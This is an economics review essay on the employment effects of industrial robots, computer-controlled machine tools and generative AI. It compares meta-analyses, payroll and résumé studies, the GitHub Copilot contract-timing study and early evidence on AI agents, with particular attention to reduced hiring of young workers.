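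A partial correlation near zero does not necessarily mean a small effect. An estimate four times its standard error has a partial correlation of about 0.15 if it comes from 722 commuting zones, but less than 0.005 if it comes from 800,000 firms, even when the two estimates imply the same number of jobs per robot. Employment at a single firm changes for many reasons, so robots explain only a tiny part of the variation. Weighting by precision gives the firm-level estimate far more influence. The employment collection of Guarascio and colleagues includes a study of nearly 800,000 firms and another of nearly 900,000 people, which helps pull the weighted averages toward zero.

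Tier reports that the average partial correlation in Borjas and Freeman's study, one of the four other American studies, is only a tenth as large as in *Robots and Jobs*. Tier treats this gap as a sign that Acemoglu and Restrepo's result is fragile, but also notes that the two studies found effects of very similar size.

Pooling studies cancels out their errors only if the errors differ between studies. Of the 32 studies in Tier's collection, 25 use the IFR's robot counts, and those 25 supply 84.5 percent of the estimates. At least 24 use some part of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. If errors in the robot counts push every estimate toward zero, the average of 2,000 estimates will also be too close to zero.

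There is also less independent evidence than the number of estimates suggests. Three studies supply 1,021 of Tier's 2,438 estimates, or 42 percent. Two of them, on Mexico and Brazil, also examine how robots in other countries affect local jobs, which is a separate question. Some of Tier's averages give less weight to studies with many estimates, but multiple estimates from the same dataset are still not independent evidence.

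Finally, averaging cannot recover the missing intercept, because nearly all the studies compare firms, industries or regions with each other.

### The puzzle of small productivity gains

The pooled productivity effect is surprisingly small compared with the earlier industry studies. For studies that relate percentage changes in robots to percentage changes in productivity, Schneider could average the effects directly instead of using partial correlations. After correction for publication bias, doubling the number of robots goes with only about 0.2 percent higher productivity. Average robot density in Graetz and Michaels' data rose about two and a half times between 1993 and 2007. By this estimate, that increase would have raised productivity by roughly 0.3 percent, whereas Graetz and Michaels calculated 5 percent. The comparison is rough because the pooled figure mixes firms, industries and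 countries.

Schneider works for both Goethe University Frankfurt and VDMA, the association of German machinery makers. The opposite conclusion would have better served any interest in promoting robots.

Small gains count against the view that robots will create jobs, because they imply a productivity effect too weak to offset much displacement.

The very small corrected effects that Schneider found on total factor productivity and labor productivity are also a problem for people who think robots destroyed many jobs. Replacing workers with robots raises output per worker even when it saves no money. So-so automation can therefore explain why total factor productivity hardly rose, but not why labor productivity in the same factories hardly rose.

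Robots may displace workers yet raise productivity only slightly if those workers move to less productive employers. Schneider cites Capello and co-authors, who found that robots had no effect on labor productivity in 260 European regions between 2013 and 2017, and who attribute this mainly to workers moving out of manufacturing. Such moves can explain small productivity gains in regions and countries, but not in the factories that installed the robots.

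Schneider found smaller gains in studies centered on the years after 2007, and also in studies limited to manufacturing and similar industries, where most robots are. This suggests that firms automated the easiest and most profitable tasks first. The decline over time would probably look even steeper if the data accounted for improvements in the quality of robots. Optimists can argue that the gains will come later, since firms first have to reorganize production and train workers, and steam power made its largest contribution to growth about a century after its invention. But if delays were the main reason for the small gains so far, studies of later years should find larger ones.

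Robots are also rare outside a few industries. In 2018, 1.55 percent of German plants used them, and even in manufacturing the share was just 8.2 percent. A large gain at a few plants can be hard to detect in national or regional figures.

In the United States, the national gain from robots could be small even if they work well. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that a robot does the work of three people at 30 percent lower cost. One more robot per thousand workers would then do 0.3 percent of the country's work and reduce total labor costs by about 0.1 percent. A gain that small would be very hard to detect in national statistics, although the same robots could have a large effect on a town that builds cars.

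## Early evidence on generative AI and jobs

Economists have had about four years to study how generative AI affects jobs, whereas the best-known robot studies cover around two decades. Most of the AI studies have found no large loss of jobs overall. Several have found that employers now hire fewer young people for work that AI can do, such as programming and customer service. It is less clear how much of this decline AI has caused, because the same occupations boomed and moved to remote work during the pandemic, and interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

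### Young workers in American payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to language models.

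Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass displacement. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in those two groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. The economists found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

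The 19 percent figure is a gap between occupations, so it overstates how many young people are out of work. When someone becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, employment falls in the exposed occupations and rises in the others, which widens the gap even though that person has a job. Across all occupations, these firms employed only about 2 percent fewer 22- to 25-year-olds than in November 2022, although employment grew in every older age group.

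News reports also quote figures of 13 and 16 percent from earlier versions of the study, which used a different method. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 by the current method, so it has grown by four points in about a year.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, but the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

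Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the type of AI use matters, using data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had the model do the task for them, but did not fall in the same way where users mostly had it help with their own work. The link between automation and falling employment was weaker for older workers. A general slowdown in office hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

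The gap may be a different size in the country as a whole, because ADP's data overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, young people's employment grew by 2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones between 2022 and 2024, and the true difference could be zero. The ADP figure for the same years is 13 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They conflict mainly on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the discrepancy. The evidence of fewer young workers is therefore much stronger for white-collar industries than for the economy as a whole.

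### Danish workers and workplaces that use chatbots

The payroll study compares occupations, so it can't show whether the employers that use AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations such as accounting, software development, teaching and office work. They linked the answers to official records of earnings, hours and jobs.

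Chatbots had spread fast. Even where employers did nothing to promote them, about 40 percent of workers had used one for work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent used one daily. In those workplaces, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found that two years after ChatGPT's release, users' earnings, hours and hourly wages had changed no differently from those of comparable non-users. The estimates are close to zero and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. They found no effect among daily users either, and no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations.

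Most users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some also had new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. About 8 percent of users reported new tasks if their employer did not promote chatbots, and 17 percent if it did. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who had changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. But people often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job, so chatbots may not have caused the faster growth.

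In Denmark, too, fewer young people now work in exposed occupations. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young people's jobs more than other workplaces did. This is the most direct evidence against AI as the cause, at least up to the end of 2024. Both kinds of employer may still have hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to take over the work. Comparing the two would not reveal this shared effect, which would be part of the missing intercept.

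### Firms that adopt AI

In the United States, junior employment did fall at firms that adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied online résumés from about 65 million workers in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, latest version May 2026). They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,000 firms in their data (3.7 percent) had done so, and these firms had about 16 percent of the jobs.

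Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it had fallen by about 9 percent at adopters relative to the others, while senior employment continued to grow faster at adopters. The fall came from slower hiring, as in the payroll data. Within these firms, junior jobs declined most in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared junior and senior employment within the same firm, which removes the influence of anything that affects both equally, such as a drop in sales. They again found a decline of roughly 9 percent. The comparison can't rule out reasons other than AI for hiring fewer beginners in particular.

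The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, which is puzzling because ChatGPT was only a few months old and few firms could have automated much work with it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, but they could not test this directly. If they are right and firms expected too much of AI, some of the hiring could return.

The American and Danish results may differ partly because they cover different kinds of firms. A Danish workplace counts as an adopter if it encourages people to use chatbots, which is a smaller step than recruiting specialists to redesign the work around AI.

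#### Fewer juniors or more seniors

The share of junior staff can fall without firms cutting junior jobs. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries to compare the foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies. The junior share fell at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because they employed more senior people. Total employment at these affiliates may have grown slightly.

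Chandar and Klein Teeselink explain such changes by splitting the effect of AI into a productivity effect and a change in task content. The productivity effect is the same for everyone at the firm. If AI makes the firm more productive, the firm needs more workers of every kind. The change in task content differs between groups, because AI may take tasks from juniors and give seniors more to do.

Suppose the productivity effect raises a firm's demand for all workers by 6 percent, while AI takes over 6 percent of junior work and adds 4 percent to senior work. Junior employment then stays about the same and senior employment grows by about 10 percent. Without the productivity effect, junior employment would fall by 6 percent and senior employment would grow by 4 percent. The junior share of employment falls by about the same amount in both cases, so a drop in that share is not enough to tell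 whether junior workers lost jobs.

The economists found only tentative evidence of modest productivity gains. Part of any such gain at a firm may also be business stealing.

#### An experiment created by contract dates

Firms that choose to adopt AI may differ from the rest in ways that also affect hiring. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, addressed this problem by using the timing of contract reviews. They studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests and explains code, at 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38 percent of American programmers. All of these firms already stored their code with GitHub and reviewed their contracts on a fixed schedule. Adding Copilot was easier during a review because the lawyers and security staff who had to approve it were already involved. Firms had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so whether a firm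 had an early review was largely chance.

A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. The reviews changed the decision of only a minority of firms, so the effect on those firms must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced their technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. They estimate that hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent and hiring of experienced ones did not change. However, the experienced recruits had more years of work experience and more advanced degrees than before.

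The reviews had no effect on hiring before Copilot's launch, or on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals afterwards. This makes it unlikely that the reviews simply coincided with general budget cuts. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the result is unlikely to help Microsoft sell Copilot to programmers.

This study gives the strongest evidence so far that generative AI itself has reduced junior hiring. But it covers only one occupation and one product, and the effect on these firms was small. The 16 fewer hires a quarter equal about 0.2 percent of an average workforce of 8,000, and neither layoffs nor the total number of technical staff clearly changed. Some of the people these firms did not hire may have found work at smaller companies.

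The data also suggest why other studies disagree. Firms that adopted Copilot early were already hiring more than other firms before its launch, so simply comparing the two groups can hide a negative effect. Hiring also slowed at firms that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7 percent of staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to conditions that affected the whole occupation. A study that compares programmers with nurses, for example, would wrongly count that part as an effect of AI.

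### Other explanations for weak entry-level hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these conditions in the payroll data. The table shows how much employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds differed between the most and least exposed occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. The estimates come from firms that were in the data from 2018 onward.

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth (percentage points) |
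|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1, weakly significant |
| All three | −8.0, not significant |

Higher interest rates can reduce hiring by making borrowing more expensive. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction work, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked and began to fall. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a different test and found no sign that junior employment at firms that adopted AI reacts unusually strongly to changes in monetary policy.

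Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and most of this reversal had happened by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting their over-hiring, the gap should have stabilized around then, but it grew for another three and a half years. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations changes the gap little, so neither layoffs in the technology industry nor a 2022 change in the tax treatment of software development can account for it.

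Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation has a larger effect, cutting the gap in half, from 18 points to 9. One possible reason is that school closures during the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, which would have nothing to do with AI. Another is that AI is good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as a range. Among occupations with few graduates, those more exposed to AI also did worse, so problems with college education cannot be the only cause.

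#### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work is the main reason employers now prefer experienced people. Beginners need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder when people work from home. The jobs people can do at home are also mostly the ones AI can help with. Across occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

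The economists used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they analyzed AI and remote work separately, they found that the junior share of new hires fell by about 5 percentage points by 2025 in occupations highly exposed to either one. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to nearly zero. Firms and regions that offered more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

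In the payroll data, the same measure of remote work explains much less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler use online résumés and define juniors mostly by position, whereas the payroll study defines them by age.

AI and remote work overlap so much that comparisons between occupations may never separate their effects convincingly. The contract dates in the Copilot study are more informative, because remote work gives a firm no reason to stop hiring junior programmers just after a GitHub review. They show that AI can reduce junior hiring, but not how much of the wider decline it explains. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI, and their data end in 2025.

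### Unemployment, payrolls and layoffs

National statistics show little sign that AI has affected jobs. In an October 2026 analysis, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations did not clearly follow the spread of AI either.

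This is compatible with the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in ADP's data, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11 percent fall in those jobs comes to at most 0.6 percent of all employment over three and a half years, which is easy to miss in national figures.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates, the group that seems most at risk, did not jump in the summer of 2026. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree, even when the count included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

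Graduates who settle for worse jobs don't show up in unemployment figures. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examined graduates by college major. Among those with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. An average for all recent graduates would show smaller losses.

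The American unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that it fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, while analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Over the year, wages had risen by 3 percent and prices by 3.7 percent. One economist whom Rainey quotes takes these figures as a sign of an economy near full employment, with hardly anyone left to hire, but Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment.

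The totals also include jobs that come from building AI rather than using it. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs in November, which Rainey links to heavy investment in AI. These gains could hide losses of office jobs, and they depend on continued investment.

Layoff announcements are the only regular statistics that list AI as a cause. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas collects them, along with employers' stated reasons. Employers announced 75,321 layoffs in November, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these, or 28 percent, to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data. From January to November they attributed 142,393 layoffs to AI, about a fifth of the total and 160 percent more than a year earlier. Announced layoffs for all reasons fell by 41 percent over the same months,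 according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

These 142,393 cuts amount to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. They are also a poor measure of AI's effect on employment. Employers may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales, and some announcements describe plans for years ahead. November's figure was more than 16 times October's, so a few large companies can determine a month's total. Most importantly, a count of layoffs leaves out reduced hiring, where most of the studies find the effect.

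Employment figures also don't measure the labor share. Johnston and Makridis (2026) report in *AI, Output, and Employment* that AI has lowered it, and the result held when they adjusted for changes that affected a whole state or industry.

### Short periods and changing tools

The early results for AI could understate its effects, because the effects of automation can take years to develop. The main American robot study covers 17 years and the German one 20. The Dutch study of automating firms followed workers for five years, and their annual losses were still growing after four. The early results could also overstate AI's effects, if firms stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI tools to be more useful than they turn out to be.

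Until 2025, most people used generative AI as a chatbot or to complete lines of code. Use has since shifted to agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running programs, searching databases and editing files. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, tracked this shift on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to more than 400 AI models. They measured use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The table shows their figures alongside the periods that the employment studies cover.

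| Study | Latest data | Time since ChatGPT's release | Agents' share of tokens on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | 2 years | 0.3% (January 2025) |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | March 2025 | 2 years, 4 months | 3.5% |
| Raymond and Dillon | June 2025 | 2 years, 7 months | 8.5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | 3 years, 7 months | 63.8% |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | 3 years, 9 months | 70.8% |

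By September 2026 the share had reached 76.8 percent. OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use, and an agent needs far more tokens per request than a chatbot, so agents' share of all requests is lower. Still, the Danish finding of no effect on earnings and hours is about chatbots. The Copilot study also ends before large companies could buy the main competing coding agents.

Borri and colleagues made the first attempt to measure the effect of AI agents across the economy. They could not observe which companies used agents, so they estimated each company's exposure from its share price. If a company's shares tend to move in weeks when the use of agents grows quickly, investors presumably expect agents to affect that company. They ranked 1,784 listed American companies by exposure just before Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, in September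 2025. Over the next six months, companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.7 percent lower growth in job advertisements. The decline was in jobs below senior level, and advertised wages did not fall.

Before the release, job advertisements had not grown more slowly at the exposed companies than at others, which supports the economists' interpretation. But share prices are an indirect measure and may also reflect other things investors learned about these companies in the same weeks. Advertisements are also not the same as hires. The estimates cover at most nine months, during which agents grew from a small share of AI use on OpenRouter to more than half.

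## Mechanisms likely to carry over from robots to AI

Economists have less than four years of data on how generative AI affects jobs, so forecasts of its later effects have to rely on evidence from older technologies. Patterns found with both robots and other kinds of automation are more likely to recur with AI. Two American studies can help identify such patterns. One covers computer-controlled machine tools, which reached factories about two decades before robots became common, and the other covers patents and occupations from 1940 to 2018.

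### Computer-controlled machine tools

A machine tool cuts, drills or bends metal. Machinists used to steer these tools by hand with wheels and levers. From the 1970s, computer numerical control (CNC) let a program guide the tool instead. In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) studied CNC's effects on seven metalworking industries and on 722 commuting zones.

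A study of computer numerical control (CNC) predicted each industry's use of the technology from the tools the industry had in 1958 and from the dates when Japanese, German and Italian exporters computerized each type of tool. Half of Japan's exported lathes had computer control by 1976, but grinding machines did not reach that level until about 1992. Aircraft makers relied on tools that were computerized early, while carmakers relied on tools that were computerized late. The study is therefore a useful check on the robot research, which depends heavily on car towns.

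The table shows what happened in an industry with 10 percentage points more exposure, roughly the gap between aircraft and cars in 1990.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | +9% |
| Labor share | −1.6 points |
| Production workers | −11% |
| All workers | −6%, not significant |
| Workers with a college degree | +19% |

The rise in output per worker and the loss of production jobs appeared in every version of the analysis. The fall in the labor share disappeared when the economists adjusted for imports or for the makeup of the workforce, so it gives only weak support to the task model's prediction.

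Local employment held up better than it did with robots. In a commuting zone with 3 points more exposure, the share of the population working in metal manufacturing fell by 3.2 percentage points. But the share working in manufacturing of any kind fell by only about 0.35 points, and overall employment did not fall. Other factories, shops and wholesalers took on more people. In the American regions most exposed to robots, by contrast, other employers cut jobs too. The census figures do not follow individuals, so some of the new jobs may have gone to newcomers while former machinists stayed out of work.

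*Automation After the Assembly Line*, an earlier version of the study, reported that total employment rose. The later version found no clear change, so the evidence for no overall loss is stronger than the evidence for a gain.

### Patents that automate and patents that augment

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) used software to compare the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers in an occupation perform, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces. Some patents counted as both. A 1976 patent for processing mail automatically counted as automation because it matched the work of mail handlers. A 1999 method for strengthening fingernails, which gives nail technicians something new to sell, counted as augmentation.

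Because inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing or shrinking, the economists used only the patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. They estimate that doubling an occupation's automation patents lowers its employment by about 3 percent over a decade, compared with other occupations in the same industry. Doubling its augmentation patents raises employment by about 2.5 percent. Augmentation patents also led to new job titles, while automation patents did not.

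Both effects appear inside and outside manufacturing, which is the best sign in this study that the robot findings extend beyond factories. The harm from automation also looks larger after 1980 than before, and the benefit from augmentation smaller, though Autor and colleagues consider their measures too rough to settle whether this shift is real. Their comparison within industries also cannot show whether innovation raised or lowered national employment.

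### People lose ground when machines take over their tasks

The robot finding most likely to hold for AI is that demand falls for workers whose tasks are automated, relative to demand for other workers. In the task model, these workers become less important to production whether a robot arm or a computer program takes over their tasks. The machine-tool and patent studies both found this fall, as the model predicts, and so did the studies of welders, assemblers and machine operators. Which workers lose tasks depends on the technology. Restrepo notes that spinning and weaving machines replaced skilled artisans, while robots and office software mostly replaced people in middle-paid jobs.

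Payroll data on young Americans support the same conclusion. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automation from other uses of Claude, only automation was associated with clearly lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds. In occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common, their employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower. The gap shrank to about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and to less than 1 point for people over 40, whose employment grew slightly faster in occupations where Claude mostly helped workers.

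These are correlations, and the classification comes from conversations with a single AI model. A stricter test would look at firms where AI has demonstrably taken over part of a job. If law firms hand much of their paralegals' work to AI, total pay to paralegals should fall relative to pay to other staff. Total pay is the right measure because employment and wages can move in opposite directions, as Autor and Thompson found. If paralegals' relative pay did not fall at most such firms, the mechanism would have failed. That could happen because, in Gans and Goldfarb's model, people can do their remaining tasks better when they have more time for them.

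#### Tasks and jobs

Many economists say AI has had little effect on employment so far because a job consists of many tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) illustrates this with radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, because software would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet the United States has a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, talk to other doctors and sign the reports. In their book *Messy Jobs*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that most jobs are also bundles of tasks that the same person has to do together.

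Forecasts shouldn't treat every exposed job as a lost job, because AI may take over only some of a job's tasks. But a firm can need fewer people even if AI can't do anyone's whole job. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the work of each of ten accountants. If the firm has no more accounts to prepare than before, eight people can do what remains. Robots also took over tasks rather than whole occupations, and German factories still lost 1.7 jobs per robot.

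Radiology is also a favorable example, because an aging population needs more scans and demand for radiologists would probably have grown anyway. Telephone operators are a counterexample, because connecting calls was most of their job and the job nearly vanished. Beginners' jobs may be closer to that case than senior ones, if beginners spend more of their time on routine work that someone else checks. The argument also depends on what AI can do now. An agent that can gather the documents, draft the report and send it takes over several linked tasks at once, so having many tasks bundled into one job protects workers less.

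### Growth at adopting firms can mislead

Business stealing can occur with any technology that lowers costs. A translation agency that adopts AI and cuts its prices may grow at its rivals' expense, as manufacturers that adopted robots did in Spain and France.

Readers of AI studies can therefore mistake growth at adopters for growth in the whole industry. Chandar and Klein Teeselink, in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, found that employment at adopters' foreign affiliates may have grown slightly, but this result doesn't show what happened at the adopters' competitors. Readers can also mistake a drop in hiring at adopters for a drop across the industry. Large firms that adopted GitHub Copilot hired fewer programmers, but smaller companies may have hired some of the people they turned away.

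Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their payroll data include few small firms, while Americans have been starting businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic. If young people are finding work at these new businesses, the data overstate their job losses. But they also cite evidence that startups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs, so new companies may have few openings for beginners.

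Comparisons between AI adopters and other firms will always have a missing intercept, but business stealing could prove unimportant. If adopters grew while their competitors' sales and employment held steady, and total industry employment rose by as much as employment at the adopters, growth at adopters would be a fair guide to the whole industry.

### Young people bear the loss through hiring

An employer that needs fewer people can stop replacing those who leave. This avoids severance pay and conflict, keeps people who know the business, and is easy to reverse if the technology works less well than expected. These advantages apply to AI as much as to robots. In both Germany and the United States, young people found fewer openings in the affected work, while people already in it mostly kept their jobs.

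| | Robots in Germany | Generative AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1994–2014 | November 2022 – June 2026 |
| Young people studied | Those who started work after 1994 | Workers aged 22 to 25 |
| Comparison | Counties with more and fewer robots | Occupations with more and less AI exposure |
| Exposed work | More than half of the lost factory jobs would have gone to new entrants | Employment 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace |
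| Existing or older workers | Stayed longer at their plants | No comparable gap |
| Other work | Gains in services outweighed the losses | Growth elsewhere offset about two-thirds of the fall |

The cases in the last row differ in how far job growth elsewhere made up for the losses. Dauth and colleagues estimate that young Germans gained more service jobs than they lost in factories. In the American data, the fall in the two most exposed groups of occupations took about 6 percentage points off young people's total employment, and growth in less exposed occupations added back about 4. Some of that growth would have happened without AI, so it doesn't measure how many would-be programmers found other work. Germany also had 20 years to adjust.

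Firms have kept their existing workers after the arrival of both robots and AI, but for different reasons. Job protection explains at least part of why German firms did so, since the increase in workers staying at their plants was larger where unions were strong. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and few programmers belong to a union. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in highly exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022, as have those in other jobs. American firms may be keeping people because they are unsure what AI can do, or because experienced staff know things that are hard to write down. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on such knowledge. Either way, the firms could quickly start cutting jobs, so American workers who have kept theirs are less secure than the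 Germans were.

The German results also cast doubt on whether protecting older workers leaves fewer jobs for young people. One more robot per thousand workers reduced manufacturing employment through fewer new entrants by 0.13 percent where unions were strong and by 0.42 percent where they were weak. The difference is within the margin of error, but a trade-off between young and old would predict the larger reduction where unions were strong.

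Unions seem to have protected American metalworkers too. In the early 1970s, about 45 percent of workers in the metal industries belonged to one. Where CNC exposure was 10 points higher, non-union employment fell by about 15 percent, while union employment did not change. When General Motors brought computerized tools to its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union accepted them and negotiated buyouts and job guarantees. Boustan and colleagues cannot tell whether unions protected workers mostly by winning guarantees like these or by slowing the purchase of machines.

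Young people may not always lose more. Deng, Mueller and colleagues (2023), who study robots in German plants, expect young workers to gain from new technology because they learn new tasks more easily. Who loses more also depends on how quickly jobs are cut. If 12 percent of a firm's customer-service staff leave each year, the firm can shrink the department by 12 percent in a year without dismissing anyone, but halving it in that time would require dismissals. When cities switched to dial telephones, operators lost their jobs almost at once, and the older ones were hurt most.

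The pattern would therefore not hold if experienced workers in exposed occupations began losing their jobs at a higher rate than other workers while firms kept hiring beginners. There is one early sign of job losses among existing workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and co-authors that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in AI-exposed work.

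### Cost savings and other jobs decide the outcome

Computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools and robots both displaced factory workers, but only robots clearly reduced total employment in the exposed American regions. Boustan and colleagues conclude that CNC must have raised productivity more than robots did. However, they did not compare the cost savings directly, and the difference may instead be that displaced machinists had better job options. Wood and plastic are harder to machine automatically than metal, so factories working with them adopted CNC decades later and still needed workers in the meantime.

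Some metalworkers also went back to school. Where exposure was 10 points higher, the share of men without a bachelor's degree who were enrolled in higher education was 2.5 percentage points higher. The average share was about 5 percent.

Even a large cost saving creates jobs in an industry only if customers buy much more when prices fall. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) followed the American textile, steel and car industries over two centuries. Employment grew along with productivity for a long time because demand was very elastic, then fell once demand became less elastic. A family that owns one set of clothes will buy more when cloth gets cheaper, but may stop once its wardrobes are full. AI could have the same mixed effects. Companies may want far more software if it becomes cheap to write, but they will not file more tax returns because each one costs less.

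The supply of other jobs also depends on demand. Autor and colleagues found that a 10 percent larger rise in demand from population changes such as aging led to about 1.8 percent more new job titles in an occupation, while competition from Chinese imports led to fewer. People displaced by AI should therefore do better where other industries are expanding, as young women did in most cities that lost their telephone operators.

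So far there is only tentative evidence of modest productivity gains at firms that use AI, which leaves the size of the cost savings uncertain. Economists could test whether the availability of other jobs affects how quickly workers recover by following customer-service workers in different cities who lose their jobs to AI. If those in cities with many openings recovered no faster than those in cities with few, and large cost savings led to no more hiring than small ones, the robot research would be a poor guide to who loses from AI.

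### Spending on AI is not the same as automating with it

A firm can spend money on machines that replace workers, machines that help them, or better versions of machines it already has. Studies of French firms partly disagree because some count robots and others count all equipment. In the patent study, occupations with many automation patents also tend to have many augmentation patents. If both double, the estimated effects nearly cancel out, and employment falls by about 0.4 percent over a decade. An economist who counted all patents together might wrongly conclude that technology hardly affects employment.

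A company can use the same AI subscription to help workers do their jobs or to do some of the work for them. It might give its lawyers a chatbot to check their arguments, or use the same model to draft contracts that junior lawyers used to write. This may be one reason chatbots spread widely in Denmark without changing the average user's pay or hours. In the American payroll data, overall Claude use had no clear link to young people's employment once the economists accounted for how people used it.

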